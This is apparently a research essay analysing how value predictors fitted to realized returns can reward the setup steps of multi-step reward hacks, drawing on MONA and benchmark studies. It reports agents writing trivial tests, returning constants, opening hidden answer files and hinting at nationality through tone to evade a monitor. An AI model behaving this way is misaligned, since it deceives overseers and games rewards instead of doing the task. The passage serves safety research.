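# When reward-hack payoffs raise the predicted value of the steps that set them up

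## Setup steps, payoff steps and rewards based on predicted value

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent attempts a task, a reward function scores its behaviour, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete recorded attempt, and its realized return is the total reward it actually received. On a long task, such as writing software or finding something on the web, a single score at the end gives little information about which steps earned it. Some developers therefore also reward the agent at each step, based on a model's prediction of how well the task will turn out.

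The obvious training data for that prediction model is past returns. If the reward function has a flaw, some past rollouts may have earned high returns by exploiting it. A model trained on those returns can then assign a high value to the early steps that made the exploit possible, even if those steps look harmless.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. Because of the last condition, the definition includes hacks that nobody notices. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of multi-step tool-use tasks, uses the term only for exploits aimed at the reward or measurement mechanism. It uses a broader term, specification gaming, for any case in which an agent meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended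 outcome.

In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns high reward. For example, a chatbot might flatter its user, or a coding agent might copy the expected test outputs into its program, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as a common behavior. A multi-step hack spreads the undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the return but insufficient alone. A setup step is an early step of this kind that makes the exploit possible but earns little or no reward by itself. The payoff step is the later step at which the agent carries out the exploit and collects the reward.

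Farquhar and colleagues built a two-turn coding task with a setup step and a payoff step. In the first turn, the agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten unit tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second turn, it writes the program. The reward uses no trusted tests. A fixed copy of the same model rates the agent's tests and gives full marks to any test with a valid input and a correct expected output. The reward for the program is the fraction of the agent's tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test-writing reward has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

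The rubric doesn't check whether the tests represent the problem, so ten copies of one easy, correct test can in principle score as high as ten demanding ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit this. By 300 to 400 training steps its tests were already rather narrow. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a string, it tried only single words and the empty string. After about 500 steps it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the numbers one to five, already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. Its measured return was high, but its score on good tests held out of training was low.

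In the sorting example, the exploit gained only 0.016 in reward. The cheating line, `return A`, is eight characters shorter than `return sorted(A)`, and each character saved adds 0.002. The honest program would have passed the same ten tests. Trivial tests increase the reward more on problems where an honest attempt might fail.

Gemini already coded well, so the experimenters prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for learning. They believe this affected exploration in subtle ways. The task also has a single-step hack. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe programs that special-cased each test in one long if-else statement. The penalty on length outweighed the gain from this hack.

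### What each training objective pays for

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes present and future reward together:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big[\,r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the state of the task at step $i$, $a$ an action, $r$ the reward, $T$ the last step and $\gamma$ a discount factor that can shrink later rewards. Because the sum includes later rewards, they count toward the value of earlier actions. Writing trivial tests earns no extra reward in the first turn, but it raises the expected reward in the second, so the agent learns to write them.

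Farquhar and colleagues propose to drop the sum and put a forecast in its place. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), uses this objective:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Approval is one form of foresight reward, which is a reward given at a step for its predicted effect on what follows. In practice, the trainer splits each recorded rollout into single steps and runs the usual update on each one, so reward from the second turn does not affect the update for the first.

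Both agents in the coding task received the same supervision. The MONA agent ended with a lower measured return but a better score on the held-out tests, and for the sorting problem it wrote `sorted(A)`.

In a 2025 interview for the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, why the agent didn't learn to write trivial tests if the rubric rewards trivial and thorough tests equally. Lindner answered that the rating model was told to check correctness but probably also favoured fuller tests a little, and that the agent had no initial habit of writing trivial ones. Nobody ran a version in which only correctness counted. The good result therefore seems to depend partly on the setup step looking slightly worse than the honest one when the agent takes it, and a foresight reward that favoured the setup step could outweigh that difference.

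The formal argument for MONA uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from an action to the states and rewards that it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could do better by controlling that quantity directly. On the graph, this requires a path from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that the agent is optimizing. By Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent picking an action has a control incentive over the immediate state and reward and over every later state and reward in the task. A MONA agent has one only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof is that the MONA agent does not optimize later rewards, and those rewards do not affect anything it does optimize.

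The agent can still gain by getting the overseer to overrate an action, and Farquhar and colleagues note that removing an incentive does not guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. Their proof that later rewards do not affect what the agent optimizes holds only if the approval does not depend on those rewards.

### Six ways to construct the approval

How far approval depends on outcomes is a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues walk through six constructions, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

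1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves from this point, and approves the action if it would help them do so. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, since the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action is on the assumption that the agent will carry on, without observing what the agent then does. Judging a plan is easier than producing one. The main experiments use this construction, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice often.
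3. The overseer hands the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. The stronger predictor may foresee that a hack will pay without mentioning that it is a hack, and the overseer then rewards it unawares.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a simulator or in the real environment, and the reward they get becomes the approval. This blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete. It leaves the agent a motive to nudge the overseer into completing one by accident.
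5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer approves on the basis of the consequences. With a perfect simulator the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The protection that remains is against hacks that rely on features the simulator lacks.
6. The overseer lets the rollout run to its end in the real environment, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA then has no benefit at all.

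The ordering is a conjecture with some support at the ends, and the paper leaves mapping the middle to future work. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began this work in the paper's small gridworld. He replaced exact approval with classifiers that estimate the probability of intended behaviour and subtract the probability of hacking. His best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, against 99.9% with exact approval, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. His training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. His classifiers also learned from examples that already separated hacked from intended behaviour, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have. He left approval based on finished rollouts for later.

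### A predictor fitted to realized returns

A value predictor is a model fitted to realized returns that outputs the expected return given the history up to and including a step. Suppose there are many finished rollouts. Write $G^k$ for the realized return of rollout $k$ and $h^k_t$ for its history up to step $t$. The developer trains the predictor $V$ to minimize

$$\sum_k\sum_t\big(V(h^k_t)-G^k\big)^2$$

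Every step in a rollout thus gets the same label, the return at the end. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $V(h)$ is the average of $G^k$ over the rollouts that pass through $h$. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) derive this in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* for maths problems, where the return is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the fitted value of a half-finished solution is the probability that it will end in a right answer. In the test-writing task, the fitted value of ten copied tests would be the average return of the rollouts that began with them, whatever program came next.

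The six constructions don't explicitly include such a predictor. It falls near the unsafe end, between letting the agent finish in a simulator and recreating ordinary reinforcement learning. Its predictions are based on real outcomes under the real training reward, including that reward's flaws. However, the agent's reward for a step is an average over earlier rollouts, not the outcome of the current one. This difference mostly disappears if the predictor is accurate for the agent's current behaviour. As Filan remarked to Lindner, approval equal to the expected return of each action under the actual reward is just normal reinforcement learning.

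Farquhar and colleagues warn against all rewards of this kind. They write that approval should not depend on direct observations of what the agent's action led to, and they note that this excludes several published methods for generating step-level feedback automatically. In the blog post, they more bluntly rule out process rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes". They object because MONA rewards only foresight that makes sense to an overseer, while a reward computed from outcomes brings back foresight that no overseer has checked. In their one experiment on this, a loan-application task, they let a frozen model finish each rollout and used the resulting return as approval, and the multi-step hack came back.

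The warning is right, I think the evidence shows, but Theorem 3.1 does not quite deliver it for a fitted predictor.

As long as the predictor stays frozen, its output for a step depends only on the history so far. No arrow runs from later states of the current rollout to the reward, so by the theorem the agent has no incentive to control those states. But earlier rollouts, including any that ended in an exploit, have already influenced the reward, so the agent can get extra reward for a setup step without any incentive to bring about the payoff. The payoff may follow anyway, because once ten trivial tests are in place, writing a short program that passes them is also the best single step.

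In the same paper, Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the underlying reward. They offer this as evidence that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy may be the one that hacks, and approval that perfectly predicted the best obtainable return would then teach the whole hack.

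### Why developers fit one anyway

Human forecasts are expensive. Lindner told Filan that producing the approval feedback probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. A value predictor needs only finished rollouts and their returns, which training already produces. Yu and colleagues trained a predictor without step-by-step annotation and used it to choose among candidate steps. With this predictor, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. In the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the success rate rose from 11% to 78.7%. These results come from search with a fixed model, not from training, and from tasks with checkable answers.

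Step labels are the main alternative to outcome labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that they clearly beat outcome labels for picking the best of many complete solutions. Yu and colleagues reply that for an unfinished solution, where the steps so far lead matters more than whether they are correct, and outcome labels capture this without extra work.

The case for rewarding individual steps is stronger when agents work on long tasks. According to *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), methods that rely on one final reward for the whole rollout cannot determine what each action contributed. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites one method that builds step rewards from finished rollouts and another that builds them from temporal-difference estimates, which use the predictor's own later outputs as labels. The survey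 *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls an accurate value function for language models notoriously difficult to train. Some developers avoid training one. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), the step scores come from a general-purpose model with no training on the task's outcomes.

A fitted predictor can also credit good steps that people would miss. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder at first. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because no human overseer would have forecast its value. Filan doubts the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He prefers the example of certain openings by Go programs, whose merit becomes clear only about ten moves later. Either way, a predictor fitted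 to game results would credit the move, since games that contain it tend to end in wins.

In Go, the reward for winning matches the goal of the game. Where the reward has a flaw, an ingenious step and a setup step can both be followed by a high return, and the predictor is fitted only to histories and their returns. An overseer who does not foresee the exploit gives the setup step no credit for its payoff, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives it full credit, less any discount. When a predictor is fitted to a mix of rollouts with and without exploits, the open question is how much of a later exploit's payoff is credited to the setup step.

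## How much credit a setup step receives

The credit a setup step receives depends on what a fitted value predictor converges to. Yu and colleagues showed that, under squared error, the best prediction for a history is the average return of the rollouts that pass through it. Other developers train with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For example, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used it in *Rewarding Progress* to fine-tune language models on success rates estimated by sampling.

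### What the fitted model converges to

Cross-entropy gives the same answer. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the average return of the rollouts that pass through some history. If the predictor outputs $v$ there, its average loss is

$$L(v)=-m\log v-(1-m)\log(1-v)$$

The derivative, $-m/v+(1-m)/(1-v)$, is zero only at $v=m$.

Squared error and cross-entropy belong to a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which measure error using a convex function. *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) credits Banerjee and colleagues with the proof that the conditional expectation is the unique best prediction for these losses. Under absolute error, however, the best prediction is the median. On a task where the reward is 1 or 0, a predictor trained this way would output whichever reward is more common, and a few exploits would rarely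 change its output.

With enough rollouts, the average $m$ approaches the conditional expectation of the return $G$ given the history $h$:

$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}[\,G\mid h\,]$$

This expectation averages over everything that can happen after $h$, including the choices of the completion policy, which is the agent or mixture of agents that produced the rest of each rollout. So $V(h)$ is the average return this policy gets after $h$ under the training reward. That can differ a lot from the return of an agent that finishes the task as the developer intended.

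The result holds in the limit of many rollouts, assuming correct outcome labels and a predictor that can give $h$ its own prediction. A label averaged over $k$ rollouts is unbiased but can take only $k+1$ values, and it is noisiest when the true success rate is near one half (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*).

### Splitting the expectation

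Now let $h$ end in a setup step. Some of the rollouts that contain it go on to exploit, and the follow-through rate $q$ is their share. Write $R_E$ for the average return of those rollouts and $R_H$ for the average return of the honest completions. Then

$$V(h)=(1-q)\,R_H+q\,R_E=R_H+q\,(R_E-R_H)$$

The term $q(R_E-R_H)$ is the hacking credit, the amount exploiting completions add to the predicted value beyond what honest completions would have added.

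Whether training encourages the step depends on the alternative. Let $V_0$ be the predicted value of the ordinary step that the setup step replaces. The net advantage is

$$V(h)-V_0=q\,(R_E-R_H)-(V_0-R_H)$$

The last bracket is the honest cost of the setup step, which is how much worse honest work goes after it than after the ordinary step. The break-even rate is the follow-through rate at which the credit just covers this cost:

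$$q^*=\frac{V_0-R_H}{R_E-R_H}$$

If the honest cost is zero, any positive follow-through rate gives the setup step an advantage. If exploits fail so often that $R_E$ is below $V_0$, the break-even rate is above 1 and the step never has an advantage.

A setup step can also raise the reward of honest rollouts. In the test-writing task of Farquhar and colleagues, for example, trivial tests raise the score of honest programs too. The setup step then scores higher even if no rollout goes on to cheat, so the credit it gets from hacking understates how much the flawed reward favors it.

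Their loan-application task shows that a setup step can earn credit even when another model finishes the rollout. The agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. By construction, the correct decision matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. When a frozen model made the decision instead, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the decisions came to depend on nationality. The frozen model only had to react to the tone, not plan the hack. If a slanted summary loses no reward when the decision-maker ignores the slant, the break-even rate is zero. The returns served as approval here, and an accurate predictor would have output their average.

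### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration, and no experiment produced them. A coding agent reaches a point where it can take an ordinary step or a setup step. A rollout earns 1 if the training reward counts it as a success and 0 otherwise. After the ordinary step, 50% of rollouts succeed, all of them honestly. After the setup step, honest completions succeed 45% of the time, because the step wastes some effort, and exploits always succeed. The predicted value of the setup step is then

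$$V(h)=0.45+0.55\,q$$

and the break-even rate is $0.05/0.55=1/11$, or about 9%.

| Follow-through rate | Predicted value | Hacking credit | Net advantage | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | 0 | −0.050 | 45.0% |
| 2% | 0.461 | 0.011 | −0.039 | 44.1% |
| 9.1% | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0 | 40.9% |
| 30% | 0.615 | 0.165 | +0.115 | 31.5% |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.550 | +0.500 | 0% |

At a follow-through rate of 2%, training discourages the setup step, even though its score already includes some credit from hacking. At 30%, training encourages the step, and almost half of its predicted success rate of 0.615 comes from exploits. If this completion policy switched from the ordinary step to the setup step, its measured success rate would rise from 50% to 61.5%, while its real success rate would fall to 31.5%.

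The break-even rate depends heavily on how much the setup step lowers the success rate of honest completions. If honest completions succeeded 49% of the time after the setup step, the break-even rate would drop to just under 2%. If they succeeded only 30% of the time, it would rise to about 29%. So the less a setup step harms honest work, the fewer exploits it needs to become attractive. Unreliable exploits raise the break-even rate more gently. If exploits succeeded 80% of the time instead of always, it would go from 9% to 14%.

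Noise matters more near the threshold. Separating 0.461 from 0.500 by two standard errors takes roughly 1,300 independent rollouts through each of the two steps, while separating 0.615 from 0.500 takes about 150. A trained predictor can pool evidence from similar histories, so it may need fewer rollouts at any one step, but a small penalty is still harder to learn than a large bonus.

A developer may instead run several continuations from a step and label the step 1 if any of them succeeds, a common recipe described in *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025). With $n$ independent continuations, a step with success rate $p$ has an average label of $1-(1-p)^n$. With four continuations, the ordinary step scores 0.938, and the setup step scores 0.916 at a follow-through rate of 2% and 0.978 at 30%. This labeling shrinks the gaps between the steps' scores but keeps their order, so the break-even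 rate remains 1/11.

The credit changes sign if the developer can recognize the exploit. Heath used an approval score that subtracts the probability of hacking, which gives the setup step $0.45-1.45q$. At a follow-through rate of $q = 0.3$, the setup step scores 0.015, below the ordinary step's 0.50.

### From credit to behaviour

A high score matters only if training turns it into behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues address this in Theorem C.4, which compares MONA with imitation. They set the approval for an action to the return that an expert policy would expect from the next state on. An agent that maximizes immediate reward plus this approval chooses, at every step, the action with the best expected return if the expert finished the task. By the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, this agent's expected return is at least as high as the expert's from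 every state. Farquhar and colleagues call this one step of improvement and count imitation as zero steps.

The proof does not require the expert to be skilled or honest. A predictor fitted to realized returns estimates the same quantity for the completion policy instead of the expert. An agent that acts greedily on an accurate predictor is therefore one step of policy improvement ahead of whatever policy produced the training rollouts. The paper specifies that this improvement is in observed reward, which here is the flawed training reward.

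In the example with a 30% follow-through rate, the greedy agent takes the setup step because 0.615 is more than 0.50. At the payoff step it always exploits, because the exploit is worth 1 and honest work is worth 0.45. It therefore earns 1.0 instead of the predicted 0.615, which was based on the completion policy exploiting in 30% of these rollouts.

At a follow-through rate of 2%, the greedy agent takes the ordinary step, earns 0.50 and never reaches the payoff step. The best policy under the flawed reward would still set up the exploit and carry it out, but one step of policy improvement doesn't find that policy because the completion policy so rarely follows through. If the approval came from an optimal policy instead, as in the paper's Theorem C.3, the follow-through rate would be 100% and the setup step would score 1.0.

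Real training moves more gradually. Setlur and colleagues analyse an idealized update, natural policy gradient, in which the probability of a step grows exponentially with its score. In its usual form, each update multiplies the odds of the setup step against the ordinary one by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the net advantage and $\eta$ the learning rate. With $\eta=1$, a frozen predictor and an agent that starts by taking the setup step 5% of the time, 20 updates at a net advantage of +0.115 raise that rate to about 34%, while 20 updates at −0.039 lower it to about 2.4%.

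### Paying the value or the change in value

A developer can reward a step with the predicted value itself, or with the change in predicted value from the previous step, $V(h_t)-V(h_{t-1})$. Xi and colleagues call the first promise and the second progress. Setlur and colleagues argue for progress because it separates what the step contributed from how good the situation already was. In their experiments on maths problems, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over the outcome reward alone, and reached that higher accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples.

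Crediting a step with the change in predicted value, rather than the predicted value itself, doesn't affect the break-even rate. The setup step and the ordinary step follow the same history, so using the change subtracts the same number from both and leaves the gap between them at 0.115. Setlur and colleagues note that swapping one kind of score for the other makes no difference in their idealized update.

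A setup step's reward differs in size and sign depending on whether it is the predicted value after the step or the change in predicted value. Suppose the completion policy nearly always takes the ordinary step, so that the predicted value before the choice is 0.50. Rewarding the value gives the setup step 0.461 at a follow-through rate of 2% and 0.615 at 30%. Rewarding the change gives it −0.039 and +0.115, and gives the ordinary step zero. With the raw value, the setup step earns a positive reward even at the 2% rate, where the change is negative. Unless the trainer subtracts a baseline, training then raises the setup step's probability each time it is sampled, and the ordinary step wins only because its updates are larger on average.

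Raw value also gives credit to steps after the setup step. Until the agent either exploits or commits to honest work, every step receives the predicted value of 0.615, even if it does nothing. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar problem without any reward hacking. When they trained a model on the raw values of a very capable completion policy, which could solve the problem from almost anywhere, the model learned only to rephrase the question. Raw value also distorts search. In one of their illustrations, a search that keeps the highest-valued candidates retains a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a better position. For the same reason, such a search would favour histories that already contain a setup step.

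Crediting each step with the change in predicted value gives an idle step nothing, but it also penalizes the agent for declining an exploit it has set up. With a 30% follow-through rate, the setup step receives +0.115 and raises the prediction to 0.615. If the agent then exploits, the prediction rises to 1.0 and the payoff step receives +0.385. If the agent turns to honest work, the prediction falls to 0.45 and that step receives −0.165. This penalty is the same size as the hacking credit, because the prediction had included a 30% chance of the exploit.

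The effect of this penalty depends on how far ahead the agent optimizes. Over a whole rollout, the changes in predicted value add up to the final return minus the starting prediction. An agent trained on this total gets +0.115 for the setup step and −0.165 for then working honestly. The net result is −0.05, the amount by which the setup step lowers the return from honest work. The later penalty cancels the credit for a possible hack unless the agent carries out the exploit. An agent trained on each step separately, as in MONA, keeps the +0.115 for the setup step whatever follows.

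*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) developed rewards of this kind to speed up learning when reward comes late. It proves that spreading a rollout's return over its steps, without changing the total, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It also proves that if each step's reward is the change in true expected return, the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every step, so the immediate reward already includes everything the agent could gain from looking ahead. These results are useful when the original reward is sound, but if it is flawed and the optimal policy hacks, the hack stays optimal, and cutting the agent's horizon to one step no longer removes the incentive to set it up.

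Rewarding each step by the change in predicted value also does not distinguish useful preparation from harmful preparation. Xi and colleagues defend progress rewards with the example of an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. The login step takes the agent no closer to the page, but rollouts that include it tend to succeed. Likewise, under a flawed reward, a step that sets up a hack does not advance the task, but rollouts that include it tend to score highly.

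Developers can also mix the two. In the scheme of Setlur and colleagues, as Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, write it out, a step earns its estimated success rate under the agent being trained plus $\alpha$ times the change in success rate under a separate reference policy. In the running example, the setup step's advantage over the ordinary step becomes

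$$(0.55\,q_{\text{agent}}-0.05)+\alpha\,(0.55\,q_{\text{ref}}-0.05)$$

where $q_{\text{agent}}$ and $q_{\text{ref}}$ are the two policies' follow-through rates. If the agent itself serves as the reference, the update only repeats what the outcome reward already teaches, as Setlur and colleagues observe, and the hack gets the same encouragement as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A reference policy that never exploits pulls the other way, but weakly. With an agent that follows through 30% of the time and $\alpha=1$, the setup step still comes out 0.065 ahead, and $\alpha$ would have to exceed 2.3 to discourage it.

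## How often the training rollouts go on to exploit

The follow-through rate in the worked example is the share of rollouts containing the setup step that go on to exploit. Developers who audit their training runs for reward hacking usually report the share of all rollouts that hack. The predicted value depends on the follow-through rate, not on the overall share, which can be hundreds of times smaller.

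### Overall share and follow-through rate

Write $s$ for the share of rollouts that contain the setup step and $f$ for the share that carry out the exploit. If the exploit is impossible without the setup, then

$$f=s\,q\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q=\frac{f}{s}$$

With the same invented payoffs as in the worked example, if the coding agent takes the setup step in one rollout out of a thousand and exploits it every time, only 0.1% of rollouts contain a hack. But every rollout that includes the setup step returns 1, so the step gets a predicted value of 1.0 and the full hacking credit of 0.55.

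If a step appears in 80% of rollouts and the agent goes on to exploit in 2% of those, then 1.6% of all rollouts contain a hack, sixteen times as many as before. The step's hacking credit is 0.011, and its net advantage is −0.039.

Rarity slows the learning, because training can only reward a step that the agent takes. The idealized update that Setlur and colleagues analyse ignores this problem. Under that update, 20 updates at a net advantage of 0.5 would raise the rare setup step from 0.1% of choices to about 96%. A real run might sample the step a handful of times per update, so the predictor would have few examples to learn from.

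A low overall share is therefore weak evidence about credit. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on two of its language models, detected hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final training run. If a setup step appeared in 10% of those rollouts, its follow-through rate could be as high as 20%, about twice the break-even rate in the worked example. If it appeared in 2.5%, the rate could be as high as 80%. The overall share is more useful for steps that nearly every rollout contains, because their follow-through rate can't be much above $f$.

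*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how far apart the conditional and overall rates can be. Its text games contain planted exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty. In one test, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 20 runs of ten Wordle games, with memory of the earlier games in the run. A hidden file in a mock file system held the answer. The models often needed several games before they first opened the file, but once a model had opened it, it almost always did so again.

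The program flags a model as soon as it opens the file, whether or not it then submits the answer. Opening the file is closer to a setup step than to a payoff step, so Roth and colleagues partly measured $s$. They also tested finished models, with no training involved. Still, a predictor fitted to such rollouts would learn that one hack in the history very probably leads to another.

In the same work, hack rates rose with task difficulty for most models and games, though each combination had only ten attempts. Difficulty should also increase the other factor in the credit, $R_E-R_H$, since an exploit gains more on a task that honest work rarely solves. Setup steps on hard tasks can therefore get more credit for both reasons.

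### Rollouts from several checkpoints

A developer who fits a value predictor will probably not throw away old rollouts, since they are expensive. If the data come from several checkpoints of the agent, with $n_c$ rollouts from checkpoint $c$, the follow-through rate in the pooled data is

$$q_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,s_c\,q_c}{\sum_c n_c\,s_c}$$

The average weights each checkpoint by the number of setup steps it contributed, $n_c s_c$, not by its number of rollouts. An agent that has learned to hack takes the setup step more often, so its rollouts dominate the average.

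Suppose a developer has 900 rollouts from early in training and 300 from late in training. The early agent took the setup step in 45 rollouts and exploited 2% of the time. The late agent took it in 180 rollouts and exploited 70% of the time. The payoffs are the same as in the worked example.

| | Rollouts | With setup step | Follow-through rate | Share of all rollouts that hack | Predicted value of setup step |
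|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 900 | 45 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.461 |
| Late | 300 | 180 | 70% | 42% | 0.835 |
| Pooled | 1,200 | 225 | 56% | 10.6% | 0.760 |

The late rollouts make up a quarter of the data but contain 80% of the setup steps. Averaging the two follow-through rates by setup steps gives 56%, and the predictor converges to the value for that rate. Averaging by rollouts would give only 19%. The ordinary step is still worth 0.50, so the pooled predictor gives the setup step an advantage of 0.26.

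Adding early rollouts does little to lower the pooled rate. Doubling them from 900 to 1,800 still leaves it at 47%. To bring it down to the break-even rate, the developer would need about 31,000 early rollouts for the 300 late ones, and only 0.5% of all rollouts would then hack.

The pooled value is too low for the late agent, which will exploit more often than 56% of the time, and much too high for the early one, for which the setup step loses reward on average. This error matters if the developer notices hacking and restarts the agent from an earlier checkpoint. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went back to earlier checkpoints three times in one run after an agent's reward collapsed. They used no fitted predictor, but a developer who kept one through such a restart would be rewarding the earlier agent for exploits that only the later one carries out.

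Task sampling can also add exploits to the training data. Zhang and colleagues give the most rollouts to tasks the agent solves occasionally, which makes sense for learning. A task the agent solved in one of its last eight attempts gets about 80 times the sampling weight of a task it solved in all eight. The weight depends only on the success rate, so if that one success was an exploit, the task still gets the extra rollouts, and the predictor trains on more examples of the exploit.

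MiMo's training lets rollouts continue across updates, so a newer version of the agent can finish a rollout that an older version began. The older version may therefore take a setup step that the newer version does or doesn't follow through on.

### The rate belongs to whoever finishes the task

The follow-through rate is a property of the completion policy. The agent under training may have a very different one.

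A gridworld experiment by Farquhar and colleagues cleanly separates how often the agent itself exploits from how often the policy behind its training signal does. The agent must push a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The flawed reward counts every box, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and be rewarded twice. The starting neural network always did this, so its own follow-through rate was 100%. The researchers then trained it one step at a time, with approval computed from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended and never exploits. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a fresh agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and describe the others as qualitatively similar.

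How often finished models follow through on an exploit varies a lot by model and by exploit. In the benchmark by Roth and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast opened a hidden solution file in 56.3% of its three-game runs, and GPT-5.4 never did. But GPT-5.4 exploited a planted bug in the game's source code in 28% of runs. A developer who picks a well-behaved model to finish rollouts can't assume it will avoid exploits nobody has tested.

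The prompt is also part of the completion policy. Instructions that forbade hacking lowered the rate for every model tested, but no prompt setting brought the overall rate to zero. A predictor fitted to rollouts with a strict prompt would therefore assign less credit than one fitted to rollouts without it, and its predictions would be too low for an agent that trains without the prompt.

### The loan-application experiments

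The loan-application task of Farquhar and colleagues gives the best evidence that a harmless-looking completer can still carry out the exploit. In this task, the agent summarizes an application and then decides from the summary alone.

The experimenters generated the applications with a program that drew age, income, gender, education and occupation at random and set expenses equal to income plus noise. They labeled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. The agent earns +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$, while one that uses it can reach 1. The experimenters prefer the agent that ignores nationality, because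 it is fairer.

A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash reads each summary and deducts up to one point for references to nationality, including indirect ones.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's reward rose above 0.4, which it could not have done without using nationality. The monitor penalized almost nothing. To test whether nationality was the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application but kept the rest of the text and the correct decision the same. An agent that ignores nationality should earn the same reward on the altered applications. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at roughly 0.4. The results were similar across five random seeds for each agent.

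The transcripts show how the ordinary agent did it. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary didn't mention where she came from in either case, but it called her debt-to-income ratio very low when she was listed as Welsh and warned that she had very little disposable income when she was listed as English.

The experimenters also accidentally ran a version with the monitor's sign reversed, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still hid it in the tone. The experimenters think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began, and that this shaped what it explored. So the monitor probably did not cause the concealment.

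#### A frozen decision-maker

In those runs, the monitor gave the MONA agent its approval for the summary. In the version with a frozen decision-maker, the approval was instead the reward for the frozen model's decision. The agent still optimized one step at a time.

The agent quickly learned to slant its summaries, even though it cannot set anything up for its own later step and shares no private code with the frozen model, which training never changes. The same nationality test confirmed that the slant affected the decisions.

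The experimenters' explanation is that a frozen completer removes the incentive to coordinate with one's future self and leaves the incentive to coordinate with the frozen model. In terms of the follow-through rate, the frozen model "exploits" whenever it lets the tone settle its decision. If it would otherwise earn the honest maximum of 0.4, and it follows the tone with probability $q$, a slanted summary is worth

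$$0.4+0.6\,q$$

A model that follows the tone in only one case out of ten already gives the slanted summary 0.06 more than a neutral one.

Although it involved no fitted predictor, this experiment is still the closest published test of the mechanism.

#### Hacks that any completer carries out

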